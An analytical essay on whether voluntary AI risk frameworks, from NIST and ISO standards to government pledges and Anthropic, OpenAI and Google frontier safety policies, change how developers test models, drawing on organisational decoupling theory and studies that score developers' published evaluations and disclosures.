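# Do voluntary risk frameworks change what AI developers actually measure?

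## What are voluntary risk frameworks, and what do they ask AI developers to measure?

A voluntary risk framework is a set of risk-management practices that an organisation adopts without being legally required to. In AI, the term covers general standards for any company that builds or uses AI, pledges that companies make to governments, and policies that the largest developers write for themselves. A company that adopts any of these commits, in varying terms, to test its systems for risk.

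A modern AI model acquires its abilities by training on very large amounts of data, rather than having them written in by its developers, so developers learn what it can do largely by testing it. A company that adopts a framework may change its tests, or it may keep the same tests and describe them in the framework's vocabulary. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what each framework asks for.

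### What a test for dangerous ability looks like

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. For example, under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy for testing models for catastrophic risk, OpenAI tests whether a model makes it easier to create a biological weapon. It asks the model about each of five stages, from the first idea to the weapon's release. Specialists write the questions, some of which cover practical laboratory problems, such as how to find out why a procedure failed. Other tests check whether the model can use tools directly, for instance to order materials online.

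A high score on such questions is a proxy for whether a person with little training would get further with the model than without it, which is what the company wants to know. An uplift trial tests this more directly. Novices attempt a task, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers compare how far each group got. METR, a non-profit that itself tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It reports that Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices on its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, and also scored the model on a public set of biology questions and on tasks involved in acquiring a pathogen.

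Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. If testers do too little, their results can underestimate the model. Developers train their commercial models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal hides whether the model could have answered. OpenAI therefore commits to testing a version that hardly ever refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best available scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Even then, OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's ability, since users may find better techniques after release.

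Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system behave harmfully. Under their policies, developers use it mostly to check safeguards. Once a company has added refusals and filters, red-teamers look for ways around them. The developer may do the testing itself (first-party evaluation) or bring in an outside body (third-party evaluation). It then publishes some of the results in a system card (also called a model card), the report on testing that it releases with a model.

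### General standards: NIST and ISO

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, issued its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions (NIST, 2023). Under Govern, an organisation sets its policies and assigns responsibility. Under Map, it works out what a system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests the system, and under Manage, it acts on the results, including deciding whether to go ahead with the system.

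Measure has 22 subcategories in four groups. The organisation first picks methods and metrics, starting with the most significant risks, and records any risk that it will not or cannot measure. It then evaluates the system for many qualities, including reliability, safety, security, privacy, fairness and environmental impact. It tracks risks over time, including those for which no good metric exists yet. Finally, it collects evidence on whether its measurements are useful. NIST also wants people who did not build the system, or independent assessors, to take part in regular assessments. On paper, this programme is demanding and in some respects broader than anything AI developers have written for themselves, since few company policies cover environmental impact.

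Under Measure 2.6, the clause on safety, the AI system is "evaluated regularly for safety risks", and the organisation must demonstrate that the remaining risk does not exceed "the risk tolerance". The organisation determines and documents that tolerance itself under the Map function, where it also identifies the risks. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and their precise threshold values to human judgment. It adds that the listed actions are not a checklist and that users may select among them.

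NIST's framework doesn't prescribe specific metrics because it covers every kind of AI system, and no single metric would suit both a tool that screens job applicants and a model that writes software. Two developers could therefore run entirely different tests, or tests of very different difficulty, and both truthfully report that they follow the framework.

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The standard deals with AI models only indirectly. It covers an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits through which it controls its work on AI. An outside auditor can certify that a company's management system meets the standard, whereas the NIST framework has no equivalent formal certification. As in ISO's other management standards, the organisation itself decides what to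 measure, how and when. A certificate is therefore evidence that a company has a process for choosing tests, but only weak evidence about how thorough those tests are.

Leading developers do refer to both documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on legal requirements, lists ISO 42001 and the NIST framework among the standards that inform the company's approach to frontier risk. But "inform" is vague, and it would be hard to identify a particular OpenAI test that exists because of either standard.

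### Pledges to governments

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. The companies promised, among other things, to do internal and external security testing of their systems before release, with attention to dangers such as biological and cyber misuse. These commitments are more specific than the NIST text because they name some risks and a deadline for testing, but they do not specify how thorough the testing must be or what result would stop a release. Outside researchers have since scored the companies on these promises.

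The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, went further. Signatories agreed to assess severe risks before deploying a model and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. This was the first government pledge under which test results were supposed to affect whether a company developed or deployed a model.

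However, each company was to choose its own thresholds and publish them in its own document, so the Seoul pledge mainly produced more frameworks. Sixteen companies signed at the summit and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published policy. The link between pledge and policy is sometimes explicit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) says it helps to satisfy both the White House and the Seoul commitments. But Seoul can hardly have prompted the policy, since Anthropic published the first version eight months before the summit.

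### The developers' own frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test its most capable models for catastrophic risk and what it will do about the results. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example that September. OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions of its framework up to April 2026.

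These policies share an if-then structure. If a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, the developer must add safeguards or stop. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, reports that in its original policy Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level and adequate protections were not ready.

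The mechanism is clearest in the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. That version worked roughly as follows.

1. Anthropic checks whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one that it tested fully. The model counts as such if its performance on relevant automated tests has risen as much as a fourfold increase in training computation would normally bring, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods have built up. If neither holds, no further testing is necessary, although the official in charge of the policy may still order it.
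2. If the model qualifies, the company maps the ways in which someone could misuse it, runs evaluations, and tests versions without the safety training that might mask an ability. It also forecasts how much better the results might get before the next round. All this should ideally take about a month.
3. The chief executive and the official in charge decide whether the model is far enough below the threshold. For weapons, the threshold is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use them.
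4. If Anthropic cannot show that the model falls short, it must act as though the model had crossed. It then needs stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model. Failing that, it must use interim measures that give the same assurance, or withdraw the model, and it must hold back training of equally capable ones until the security measures are in place.

The fourth step puts the burden of proof on the developer by counting an inconclusive test as a bad result. The NIST framework has no such rule. A developer that followed the rule would also have a reason to build better tests, since only a convincing negative result would let it avoid adding new safeguards.

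OpenAI sets two levels for each risk it tracks. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified adequate protections. Every covered model goes through automated tests before deployment. An internal committee reviews the results and can order slower and more expensive work, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

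Such thresholds can have practical consequences. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework.

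Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google commits to conducting "a critical capability assessment prior to the first external deployment" of a new frontier model, though a footnote exempts low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google investigates and draws up a response plan. If it judges that the risks remain acceptable and the critical level is still distant, the plan may consist of updating the alert threshold.

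### How specific are the clauses?

A testing clause constrains a developer to the extent that it specifies which risk to test for, how and when to test, what the threshold is, and what happens if a model crosses it. The table compares the main texts on these five points. For the three developers, it gives the thresholds for biological or similar weapons.

| Text | Risk | Method | Time | Threshold | Consequence |
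|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, Measure 2.6 | Safety risks that the user has identified | User's choice | Before deployment and regularly in operation | User's own risk tolerance | A decision on whether to proceed, with no fixed rule |
| Seoul commitments | Severe risks | Company's choice | Before deployment; during training as appropriate | Company must set its own | No development or deployment if risks stay above it |
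| Anthropic, 2025 version | Weapons; automated AI research | Tests on models without safety training | After a set gain in ability or six months of improvements | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Stronger safeguards, or restriction |
| OpenAI, 2025 version | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | Automated tests, with deeper studies on request | Before each covered deployment | Meaningful help to novices, against a 2021 baseline | Safeguards before deployment; a halt at the higher level |
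| Google, 2026 version | Weapons; cyber; manipulation; AI research and misalignment | "Early warning" evaluations | Before first external deployment | Help to actors with low to medium resources, adding harm on a severe scale | Release only after internal reviewers accept the remaining risk |

The developers' own policies are the most specific, but they still require judgment, because their thresholds describe events in the world and their tests produce scores. Somebody has to decide what score on a biology test amounts to "meaningful" help for a novice. OpenAI sets indicative scores in advance for its automated tests, but the policy does not list them, and the final determination rests on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Anthropic required red-teaming good enough to show that realistic attackers would very probably fail, but said it was not specifying the number of hours, the level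 of access or the criteria for a pass. A developer could satisfy the wording of either policy with a thorough test or a fairly thin one.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a partly numerical threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if, among other conditions, it observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate. But the company also says it cannot give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It promises to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, in addition to the system cards that accompany new models, so it commits itself more firmly to explaining its reasoning than to running any particular test.

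These three companies are not typical, either. Of the twelve policies that METR compared, nine contained capability thresholds, nine covered the timing or frequency of evaluations, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven dealt with elicitation. This is a serious gap, because a threshold offers little protection if the developer is allowed to test for it half-heartedly.

### How voluntary is voluntary?

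The law once left companies almost entirely free to ignore voluntary frameworks, but in practice that freedom varies. A government department or a large corporate customer can write a standard into its contracts, and a supplier that wants the business must then follow it. Legislators can let a company cite its adherence to a recognised standard as a defence when someone sues it or a regulator investigates. Neither makes adoption compulsory, but a company that refuses can lose business or a legal defence.

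Since 2025, some of these voluntary practices have become legal requirements. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework of their own, and the European Union's Code of Practice asks its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk. GovAI describes the developers' own policies as a foundation for the Californian law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most initiatives to manage AI risk were still voluntary, and that only a few jurisdictions had made some practices legal requirements.

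The developers have responded by keeping one set of documents for their voluntary frameworks and another for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with the Californian and European rules. Its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic calls its scaling policy "our voluntary framework" and addresses Senate Bill 53 in separate compliance documents. A developer in California must describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk, but it still chooses the thresholds.

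## How can a change in measurement be told from a change in paperwork?

A framework can affect a developer at four levels, and a change at one level is only weak evidence of a change at the next. A test of whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon can serve as an example.

1. The developer writes the test into its policy. The text itself is enough to show this, and earlier versions show whether the clause is new.
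2. The developer runs the test. A dated result for a named model would show this, and the raw logs would show it better. Neither shows that the test is new, since the company may have run it for years before writing it down.
3. The developer runs the test differently. It covers new risks, puts more effort into elicitation or tests more often. To establish this, a researcher would have to compare methods before and after adoption, such as how many hours the testers spent and whether they had a version of the model that didn't refuse.
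4. The result alters a decision. The developer delays a release, adds a safeguard or stops training, and records from the time show that it did so because of the result.

The fourth level is the hardest to observe. If a test finds nothing alarming, the release goes ahead as planned whether or not the company pays attention to its tests, so a long run of unchanged decisions is poor evidence either way. The informative cases are those in which a result was bad or inconclusive and acting on it would have had a downside for the company.

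Much of the published research on frameworks concerns the first level. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They acknowledge that the documented commitments may not reflect what the companies do. They also found many commitments too vague for anyone to determine whether the company had kept them, which would be a problem even for a researcher with full access to the company's records.

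Some disclosures reach the higher levels. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, before using it widely inside the company. That claim is about a particular model and includes a duration that someone could in principle check. An outsider still can't tell from it whether a bad result would have kept the model from staff.

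### Why a company might adopt a test and not run it

Sociologists were studying the gap between policy and work long before AI developers had safety policies. The standard account is Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Field research had repeatedly found that staff broke the rules, managers did not implement decisions, and inspections were too vague to control anything. These findings conflicted with earlier theories, which held that organisations create departments, rules and procedures because these help coordinate complicated work. Meyer and Rowan wanted to explain why formal structure spreads even when it does not control the work.

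They argue that organisations adopt a structure when the society around them regards it as the proper and rational way to do things. They call such beliefs "myths" because people take them for granted without checking whether the structure works. A company with a personnel department or a research unit looks modern and responsible, and is harder to accuse of negligence. It gains legitimacy, which brings money and support, whether or not the department achieves much.

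The rules that earn an organisation legitimacy are general, but its work is specific, so the two often conflict. Close inspection would merely make public what Meyer and Rowan call "a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". Organisations avoid this by decoupling, or separating their formal structure from their daily work. Managers delegate to professionals and avoid inspecting the work too closely, while formal inspection and evaluation continue as ceremonies. Organisations also replace measurable goals with ones they can always meet. A hospital, for example, counts the patients it treats and avoids data on how many it cures.

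Bromley and Powell later named this gap policy–practice decoupling. In its simplest form, a developer has a test in its policy but never runs it, which breaks the link between the first level and the second. Decoupling can also occur at higher levels, wherever the company has made a promise. If the policy requires testers to use a version of the model without refusals and they test the ordinary one, decoupling occurs at the third level. If the policy requires a halt and the company continues, it occurs at the fourth. If a company promises only to test "as appropriate", it is hard to show that it has broken its policy at any level.

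Meyer and Rowan thought decoupling was most likely where outsiders find it hard to judge the product, as with schools, and less likely where customers can inspect it, as with cars. AI developers resemble both. Customers soon notice if a model writes bad software, but they have no practical way to tell whether the developer properly tested its ability to help with weapons. The theory therefore gives some reason to expect the same company to control commercial performance tightly and tests for catastrophic risk more loosely.

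It also implies that companies will make unfavourable changes less visible than favourable ones. Consistent with this, Zhu (2026) found in *Silent Revision* that developers announce weakened commitments less often than strengthened ones. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) extends the argument to AI governance generally. It proposes that regulatory pressure leads organisations to add ethics committees, audit procedures and reporting systems without a proportionate gain in control over what they deploy. The paper is conceptual and does not test this claim.

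A company can decouple its practice from its policy without intending to deceive anyone. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies, and found that companies facing identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where a company responded locally, without coordinating across the firm, the gap could be intentional or unplanned. A developer that skips a promised test may be hiding something, or its safety team may have had too little time and too few people. An outsider sees the same missing result in both cases, but more staff would help the second developer and probably not the first.

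### When the test runs but serves no purpose

A company can also do everything its policy requires and achieve little by it. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this means–ends decoupling and argue that it has become more common and more consequential than the older kind, in which organisations don't follow their policies. They reason that outsiders now demand transparency and accountability, so organisations face growing pressure to do what their policies say. But when nobody knows quite how an activity relates to its goal, monitoring the activity doesn't ensure that the goal is met. They expect organisations in this position to become more complex internally, to keep reforming themselves, and often to divert resources from their main purpose.

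Under means–ends decoupling, a developer meets the first two levels, because the test is in the policy and staff run it on every model. The developer fails at the fourth level, either because the people who decide on release ignore the result or because the test is so poor a proxy for the danger that a sensible person would ignore it. A developer can also meet the third level without measuring the danger any better. A company that starts running an easy biology quiz every month instead of twice a year has changed how it tests but has learned nothing more about whether a novice could make a weapon.

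The same practice can also mean different things in different organisations. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen non-profits in the San Francisco Bay area, of which 93 had a strategic plan or were writing their first. The documents they called strategic plans varied widely. Some leaders had become fervent believers in planning, while others struggled or failed to put their plans into practice. The evidence is mostly the leaders' own descriptions, because the researchers obtained copies of only a few plans. Still, it is a reason not to treat the number of developers who "do red-teaming" as a measure of how much testing is done.

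Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, questioned whether the newer concept, means–ends decoupling, still belongs to the tradition it came from. Meyer and Rowan held that society defines the technical properties of an organisation's output, so nobody can discover them simply by looking. But to accuse a company of means–ends decoupling, an analyst must know what the end is and have an independent way to tell whether the company is reaching it. That may be unrealistic for schools or charities. It is feasible for some AI tests, because an uplift trial can show whether scores on a biology quiz are a good proxy. For rarer or more speculative dangers, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control, the analyst may have no better measure than the developer's own, which makes the charge much harder to prove.

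### Checking what is easy to check

*The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) gives reasons to doubt that inspection is enough to remedy decoupling. Power argues that political demands for accountability led organisations to formalise their performance and make it auditable, and that audits impose their own values, often harming the organisations being audited. Auditors drift towards checking whatever is easy to check. In AI, a reviewer can easily confirm that a company ran a named test before release and filed the report, but judging whether the elicitation was thorough enough takes expertise, and experts may disagree. If reviewers reward completed tests and filed reports but can't assess the elicitation, a developer has reason to spend its effort on reports.

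Power, whom Bromley and colleagues quote, suggests that it is a warning sign when an organisation sets up units specifically to manage the audit. The audit takes place, but the unit shields everyone else from it. This is ambiguous evidence about a developer, because a company that took testing very seriously would also need people to deal with auditors. Such a unit is suspicious only if the staff who train and release models never have to respond to what the auditors find.

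A ceremonial commitment can still become a real practice. A company that has publicly promised to test for biological risk needs someone to write the questions, so it hires a biologist. She builds software to run the test, which makes the next test easier to run. She and her colleagues come to see testing as their job, and object if a manager wants to skip it. Meyer and Rowan allowed for something like this. They observed that people who commit to an organisation's public face also commit to making things work backstage, and they denied that the resulting confidence was fraudulent. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), which applies this body of theory to technology companies, argues that individual employees often have considerable discretion and can narrow the gap between policy and practice by acting on values their company adopted only symbolically.

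This reply is persuasive about the second level and sometimes the third, but weaker on the fourth. Bromley and colleagues point out that employees can absorb the values of auditing so thoroughly that they keep supplying the information even when this is unrelated to performance or undermines it. Staff can thus be sincere about testing even when the tests have no bearing on whether a model is released. To tell whether a symbolic commitment has become substantive, it would help to know whether testers can delay a release and whether they keep their budget when a deadline is tight. Researchers have applied the same distinction between symbolic and substantive adoption to security technology in hospitals, where outcomes are easier to observe.

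### Careful companies sign first

Even with good data on which companies run a test, comparing those that signed a pledge with those that did not is subject to selection bias. Companies that already test a lot give up little by promising to test, so they are more likely to sign.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the sixteen signatories on public evidence that they had kept their commitments. Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher, and the top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of major AI developers. Signing early may have given these companies longer to improve, but they are also among the largest in the field, with the most capable models and the most public attention, and would probably have tested more than the others anyway. The study covers only signatories,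 so it has no comparison group.

To see how far selection can mislead, suppose ten companies sign a pledge and ten do not, and a researcher knows how many in each group run a given test before and after the signing.

| Invented data | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten signatories | 6 (60%) | 8 (80%) | +20 points |
| Ten non-signatories | 2 (20%) | 4 (40%) | +20 points |
| Gap between the groups | 40 points | 40 points | 0 |

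Subtracting the non-signatories' change from the signatories' change gives (80 − 60) − (40 − 20) = 0, so on this measure the pledge had no effect. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. A researcher who saw only the "after" column would find a gap of 40 points and might attribute it all to the pledge. One who followed only the signatories would attribute 20 points to it.

Even the zero is inconclusive. Only four signatories were not already running the test. If no company dropped it, half of those four adopted it, compared with a quarter of the eight non-signatories that lacked it. By that measure the pledge seems to have helped, but the numbers are so small that one company's decision would change the result.

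### Nobody sees what would have happened otherwise

The calculation also assumes that without the pledge the signatories would have changed by as much as the non-signatories did. Nobody can check this directly, because that would require observing the same company in the same year both with and without a framework. Non-signatories may have copied the signatories' tests, in which case the pledge raised testing in both groups and the calculation gives zero even though the pledge had an effect. The signatories' models may also have become dangerous faster, which would have led them to test more with or without a pledge.

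In AI, it is especially hard to tell whether a commitment led to a new test. In the years after the first pledges, models became much more capable, legislators passed laws on testing, and large customers began to ask about safety, any of which could have prompted one. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report some months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what they did because of it. Such reports would help, but a company has an interest in the answer, and its managers may not know it.

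A test that first appears shortly after a framework requires it is better evidence that the framework changed what a company measures than a test that appeared two years earlier. If a company's policy covers only some risks and testing grows only for those, general growth in the safety team is a less likely explanation. Perhaps the most direct evidence would be an internal message in which somebody orders a test because the policy requires it. Staff can also describe such decisions in interviews, though they may misremember or favor the company.

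### Disclosure can change while testing stays the same

Researchers seldom know who runs a test, only who has published something about it. Wang and colleagues gave a company zero on an item if they did not find enough public evidence that it had kept that part of its promise. They acknowledge that a company may comply without publishing anything, since only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required disclosure. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Some may protect them badly, while others may have kept quiet because describing security measures can help attackers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests that developers may also be reluctant to publish information on safety measures if it points to weak internal practice.

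The share of companies that outsiders see testing equals the share that test multiplied by the share of those testers that disclose it. In another invented case, half of all companies run a test both before and after a pledge. Before the pledge, 40% of the testers disclose it, so outsiders see 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, of companies testing. The pledge raises the share of testers that disclose to 80%. Outsiders now see 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, of companies testing, which is twice as many as before, although no company has changed what it does internally.

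A real increase in testing can also go unnoticed. If testing rises from 50% to 80% of companies while disclosure among testers falls from 40% to 25%, the share of companies that visibly test stays at 20%. A comparison group does not solve the problem. If signing a pledge makes companies more open but does not change their testing, visible testing rises only among signatories, and a difference-in-differences estimate would show an effect on testing where there is none. This could have happened with the White House pledge, which included a promise of public reporting.

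The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates AI developers on how much they disclose about their models and practices. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. Much of the rise came from a change of method. In the second round, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and companies used these to publish new information about an average of 16.6 of the 100 items. Seven months is a short time to transform a company's practices, so the higher scores may reflect fuller documentation more than changed practices.

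The average then fell to about 41 in 2025. By then the researchers had revised the items, added companies and compiled the information themselves for six that had not submitted a report. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, which Wan and colleagues take as a sign that scores depend heavily on effort. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation it used in training, but it did not do so in 2025. The index is designed to measure transparency, and these changes are legitimate findings about transparency, but they give little evidence of whether safety testing increased or decreased.

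More access would remove much of this uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outside assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks remain limited, partly because little information is public and no standardised external audits exist. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors verify developers' safety claims using deep, secure access to non-public information. It observes that developers can currently substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses such information. An auditor with this access could establish whether a test ran, how well it was done and what the company decided afterwards. To establish that the framework was the reason for the test or the decision, the auditor would also need records from before the company adopted it.

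## What does the public record show developers testing?

Outsiders lack an auditor's access, so they have to work from what companies publish. Three research teams have scored these publications and found that a handful of large developers publish results of tests for dangerous abilities, while many others describe their testing too vaguely for anyone to assess it. They also found that developers now publish less about bias and environmental impact than they did in 2022, before the first pledges.

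### Red-teaming under the White House pledge

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the pledge, and applied them to all sixteen signatories. They used only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1. The companies satisfied 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13%.

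These totals are a poor measure of how much a company tests, because only five of the 30 indicators directly concern testing. Others cover things like bug bounties and training courses for workers. Companies could also earn points without doing anything. Those whose flagship models don't produce sound or images automatically received all four points for watermarking, as many as Apple earned in total. Palantir received full marks for protecting model weights because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. The paper's abstract evidently counts Palantir as a zero instead. It gives the number of companies scoring zero for weight security as eleven and the average as 17%, while the score table shows ten companies and an average of 23%.

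The five indicators on testing give a more useful picture.

| Indicator | Companies credited, of 16 | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | 7 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| External red-teaming | 8 | Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| Red-teaming for every risk named in the pledge | 2 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Publishing safety evaluations | 5 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI |
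| Publishing results of adversarial tests | 5 | Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |

Every signatory had promised internal red-teaming, but the researchers found adequate public evidence of it for fewer than half. Only Anthropic and OpenAI met all five indicators. Google and Meta tested for a wide range of risks but lost the point for coverage, partly because they had not described red-teaming of how their models use tools and interact with other systems.

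### What a zero can hide

A zero meant only that there was too little public evidence, and the standard for internal red-teaming was fairly strict. A company had to distinguish internal from external red-teaming and show that the internal work covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Salesforce reported 19 internal exercises and still scored zero because it did not say which risks they covered. Adobe, Apple, IBM and Inflection also described internal testing without enough detail. Stability AI reported red-teaming but did not say whether its own staff or outsiders had done it. Of the nine companies that scored zero, only Cohere, Palantir and Scale AI had published nothing that the researchers could find about red-teaming their own products internally.

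On a lenient count, thirteen of the sixteen companies reported some red-teaming that may have been internal. Thirteen is probably closer than seven to the number that did any, though seven is a better estimate of how many showed they had done what the pledge asked.

The count for safety evaluations depends just as much on the standard. To earn the point, a company had to publish tests for severe dangers, such as help with weapons or risks to children. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had published safety results, but none on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cohere had tested for toxic and biased output, and Apple had measured how its models responded to hostile prompts. Five other companies had published the required tests, so ten in all had published safety tests of some kind. Some companies that had not published the required tests may have thought their models too weak to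 help anyone build a weapon. The original pledge of July 2023 applied only to models more powerful than any then available, although the White House extended it in September to each company's own most advanced model.

Points can also be misleading. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned a point for external red-teaming only because they had taken part in the 2023 Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. IBM had hired an outside company to red-team its Granite model, which may well have been a more thorough test, but it received no point because it did not explain how the work was done.

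The scores also required a good deal of judgment. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 76% of them before discussing the rest. Companies earned about half of all the points, so two people guessing at random in that proportion would have agreed about half the time. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the pledge's vague wording. A promise is unlikely to put much pressure on a company's testing budget if careful readers cannot agree on whether the company has kept it.

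Even a well-deserved point may reflect a test that a company ran before it made its commitment. The automated searches that supplemented the manual ones covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, but no company signed until July.

### Were the early signatories better?

Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. These two comparisons largely overlap, because six of the seven July signatories belong to the Forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. Its score suggests that signing early did little by itself to raise scores, though one company is not enough to establish this.

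The researchers also gave companies points directly for Forum membership, crediting members with sharing information with other companies and with belonging to a body that shares information on risks. These two indicators out of 30 are worth almost 7 percentage points, or about a fifth of the gap between members and non-members. Much of the remaining gap may be due to selection bias. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices were a better match for the commitments.

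Asking the companies directly produced similar results. A year after the first signing, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found that companies had taken steps on red-teaming and watermarking and had invested in safety research, but she found less evidence of progress on information sharing and public reporting. The companies had an interest in appearing to have kept their word, so their replies provide little independent confirmation.

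### Bias, energy use and other social effects

Unlike the White House study, which covers a single point in time, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tracks developers' reports over several years, so readers can see whether reporting grew after the pledges. The researchers checked 186 reports that developers had published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outside researchers, for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

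The researchers scored each source from 0 to 3 on each subject. Saying nothing earned 0, and a vague statement that the company checks for bias earned 1. A concrete result with little explanation of the method earned 2. A 3 required enough detail for a reader to understand the result and put it in context. For environmental and financial costs, the researchers looked instead for information on hardware and the resources used. The scale measures how fully a source reported a test, so a poor test with a complete write-up would earn a 3.

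Developers' own evaluations averaged 0.77, against 2.64 for third-party evaluations. This gap exaggerates the difference in care. The researchers found third-party studies by searching for work on each subject, so a study generally entered the data only where it had something to report. They scored each developer's release report on all seven subjects and gave it a zero for any it left out. The comparison still shows that someone who wants a detailed account of a model's biases will usually do better with an academic paper than with the developer's report.

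Outsiders can test a model's answers for bias, but they can't fill every gap, because only the developer knows how much electricity training used or whom it paid to label the data. Half of the release reports contained nothing on sensitive content, the subject that developers covered most often. Two thirds contained nothing on bias, 83% nothing on privacy, and 92% nothing on the working conditions of labellers and moderators. The researchers found no third-party evaluations of those working conditions either.

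The trend is the most relevant part of the study. The table shows the average scores of release reports for the third quarter of each year, plus the first half of 2025 to show the most recent change.

| Quarter | Models | Bias | Environmental costs | Sensitive content | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, third | 4 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 2023, third | 12 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
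| 2024, third | 22 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| 2025, first | 14 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| 2025, second | 22 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| 2025, third | 11 | 1.09 | 0.18 | 1.36 | 0.66 |

Bias reporting fell steeply until 2024 and recovered much of the loss in the third quarter of 2025, when reporting on sensitive content also rose. Environmental reporting did not recover. Reuel and colleagues say it declined after the third quarter of 2023, but most of the drop in their quarterly averages had already happened by then. The early figures and the late rise are both based on very few models, so a few detailed reports could have produced the rise.

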